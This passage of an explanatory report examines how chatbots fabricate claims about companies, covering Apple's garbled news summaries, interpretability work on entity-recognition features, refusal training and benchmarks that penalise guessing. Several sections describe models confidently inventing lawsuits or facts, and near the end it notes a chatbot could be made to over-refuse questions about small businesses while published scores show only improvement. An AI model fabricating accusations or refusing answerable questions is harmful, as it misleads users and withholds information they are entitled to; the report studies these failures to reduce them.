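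The BBC complained to Apple in December 2024. Apple did not respond until January, when it promised only an update to make clear that AI had written the summaries. Press groups said this was not enough, and the software garbled more headlines, including one from the *Washington Post*. Apple then switched off the summaries for news and entertainment apps.

The BBC might have had a reasonable trademark claim, since the logo indicated that the words were the BBC's. But BBC News reports complaints and public criticism but no lawsuit, and embarrassment over a heavily promoted new feature is enough to explain Apple's decision.

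Apple brought back its summaries of news notifications in July 2025, in a test version of its next iPhone software, and let users choose whether to turn them on. According to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025), Apple put the summaries in italics, labeled each one as the work of its AI and said it had improved them. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* reports that users also saw a warning in red, "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines", and could report problems.

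The label is an improvement because it tells readers that the BBC did not write the summary. It also helps the developer under trademark law. The warning probably does less, since people read summaries to avoid opening the article.

### How a model detects a name it doesn't know

Blocking a name or withdrawing a product does not change the model's tendency to guess. To make the model decline to answer only when it lacks the facts, a developer needs some sign of whether the model has them. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a sign inside small models, including two from the Gemma 2 family.

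The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got everything wrong. They discarded the names in between.

They then examined the model's internal state just after it had read each name. This state is a long list of numbers, which a tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks down into a large set of features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many correspond to something a person can recognize. For each feature, the researchers calculated a separation score:

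score = share of known names that activate the feature − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature that was active for 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. Subtracting the known share from the unknown share instead finds features that mark unknown names. The researchers looked for features that worked for all four kinds of name and found the best ones in the middle layers. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another to "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*.

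To find out whether these features affect what the model does, the researchers changed them directly:

new state = old state + α × d

Here d is the direction that represents the feature, and α sets how strongly to push the state in that direction. The researchers asked the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. It declined to answer almost every time when they strengthened the "unknown" feature, and far less often when they altered the model so that it could no longer use that feature. Strengthening either feature could also cause errors. The model declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player when the "unknown" feature was strengthened. Strengthening the "known" feature made it give made-up facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, after it had previously declined to answer a question about him.

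The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. All these models are very small by current standards, and none of the names tested belonged to a company. Still, the experiments show that whether a model declines to answer can depend on a recognizable internal signal, which a developer could in principle check before showing the answer to a user.

### Why a half-familiar name can trigger an invention

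The signal marks whether the model recognizes a name, but a user usually wants a particular fact. Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude found that familiar names can switch off the model's default tendency to decline. When the researchers asked an older Claude model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked about a less famous researcher, it said that it could not confidently name a paper.

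Something similar could easily happen to Brindlemark. Thousands of shop listings mention its ladders, so a model may recognize the name, but no web page discusses lawsuits against the company because there are none. If someone asks, "Why did the attorney general sue Brindlemark?", the familiar name switches off the model's tendency to decline. The question implies that there was a lawsuit, so the model makes up a likely year and complaint. It might have declined to answer the same question about a firm it had never come across.

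Half-familiar companies are therefore the ones a developer most needs to study, and they resemble the names that Ferrando and colleagues discarded. But the researchers also found other features that seem to represent uncertainty and help predict wrong answers, even when the model does not decline to answer. A developer could use these features to decide when to search for evidence, which would cost less than searching before every answer.

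### Training a model to decline

Developers were already training models to admit ignorance before courts had said much about AI defamation. Google's report on Gemma 2, which Ferrando and colleagues quote, says that training examples that encourage refusals improved the models' scores for factual accuracy. Meta described its method for Llama 3 in 2024:

1. Take a passage from the model's training text and have a model write a factual question about it.
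2. Have the model answer the question several times without seeing the passage.
3. Compare the answers with the passage.
4. If the answers are consistently detailed and wrong, write a refusal and train the model to give it.

The stated purpose of both methods is accuracy, which developers also want for commercial reasons. Legal risk may have encouraged the work, but neither company cited it, and the lawsuits and the training probably overlapped by coincidence.

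Llama 3.1 belongs to the family that Meta trained this way, yet Starbuck says it was the model that first placed him at the riot. One likely reason for such failures is that the questions in step 1 come from real documents. Training on them can teach a model to decline when it can't reproduce a documented fact. It gives the model much less practice with events that never happened, such as Starbuck's supposed presence at the Capitol, because there are no documents about them to draw questions from. A developer could fill the gap by writing questions with false premises about real companies, such as asking for the outcome of a lawsuit that nobody filed, and rewarding the model for answering that it has no information about such a case.

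Too much of this training would make the model decline questions even when it knows the answer. Some companies have cheated their customers, so the training set also needs questions about real lawsuits, with the correct answers. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse any question that links a company to an accusation.

### Checking each sentence against its source

Attaching links to an answer, as Google did in the Munich case, doesn't ensure that the linked pages support it. A proper check compares each claim in a draft answer with its source, as Xu and colleagues did with finished overviews. If the source doesn't support a claim, the system can delete the claim, rewrite it or search again before the user sees the answer.

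When a claim is about a company, the check must also confirm that the source is about the same company. Suppose a draft says that Anna Mae's in Millbank, Ontario, will close on July 31, but the source is about an Illinois bakery of the same name that will close that day. A check of the wording alone would approve the claim, so the check should also compare the town, address or website. Google's later warning not to confuse the Munich publishers with the other firm was useful, but it came after the damage and covered only the companies that had complained.

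Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell tools that test whether an answer follows from supplied documents. Any of them would therefore find it hard to argue in a negligence case that such a check is impossible, though they could still object to the cost and delay. Google has not said whether it runs such a check on every AI Overview. If it does, the check missed most or all of the unsupported claims that Xu and colleagues found.

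### What developers' published rules ask of their models

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company's models should behave, ranked the possible outcomes of a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This is close to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend, because it ranks no answer above a wrong one.

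The ranking depends on how confident an answer sounds and whether it is right, not on its subject. A wrong opening year and a false accusation of fraud would rank equally low if stated with equal confidence, although only the accusation is likely to lose Brindlemark an order. To follow the ranking, a model also has to estimate when it is likely to be wrong, which is harder with half-familiar names.

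In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance where relevant and to avoid expressing more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic also asks Claude to consider legal, financial and reputational harm to the company that results from Claude's own behavior. This is unusually direct evidence that a developer wants legal risk to affect its model's decisions. It doesn't show that any particular lawsuit led to this guidance, and the rule on uncertainty would make sense even without the risk of lawsuits.

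### What tests show about errors and declining

OpenAI published a helpful comparison in September 2025, when it announced Kalai and colleagues' paper. It gave two of its smaller models the same set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model gave slightly fewer right answers, so a ranking by right answers alone would put it second, but it made about a third as many errors. With the values used earlier for a right answer (1), an admission of ignorance (0.2) and an error (−1), the older model would score about −51 on 100 questions and the newer one about 6.

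Even the newer model was wrong on more than half of the questions it attempted. Both models answered from memory, and the questions were deliberately difficult, so these rates are a poor guide to the accuracy of a current chatbot that searches the web. But they show that a developer can cut errors sharply while losing almost no correct answers.

Some tests now penalize guessing. AA-Omniscience, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining to answer. At launch, only three of the models tested gave more right answers than wrong ones.

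Neither test separates famous companies from obscure ones. *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* compared publicly traded companies by size, but only on their finances. There is also no standard measure of how often chatbots decline to answer questions about a company that they could answer correctly. A developer could therefore reduce its chatbot's errors about small businesses by making it refuse to discuss them, and its published scores might show only the improvement.

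A useful test would cover real and invented lawsuits against well-known, moderately known and obscure companies. It would count false accusations separately from other errors, and refusals to report a real lawsuit separately from answers that correctly state the model lacks the information. It would also include several indirect versions of each question, because Meta's block on Starbuck's name failed when a user described him without naming him.
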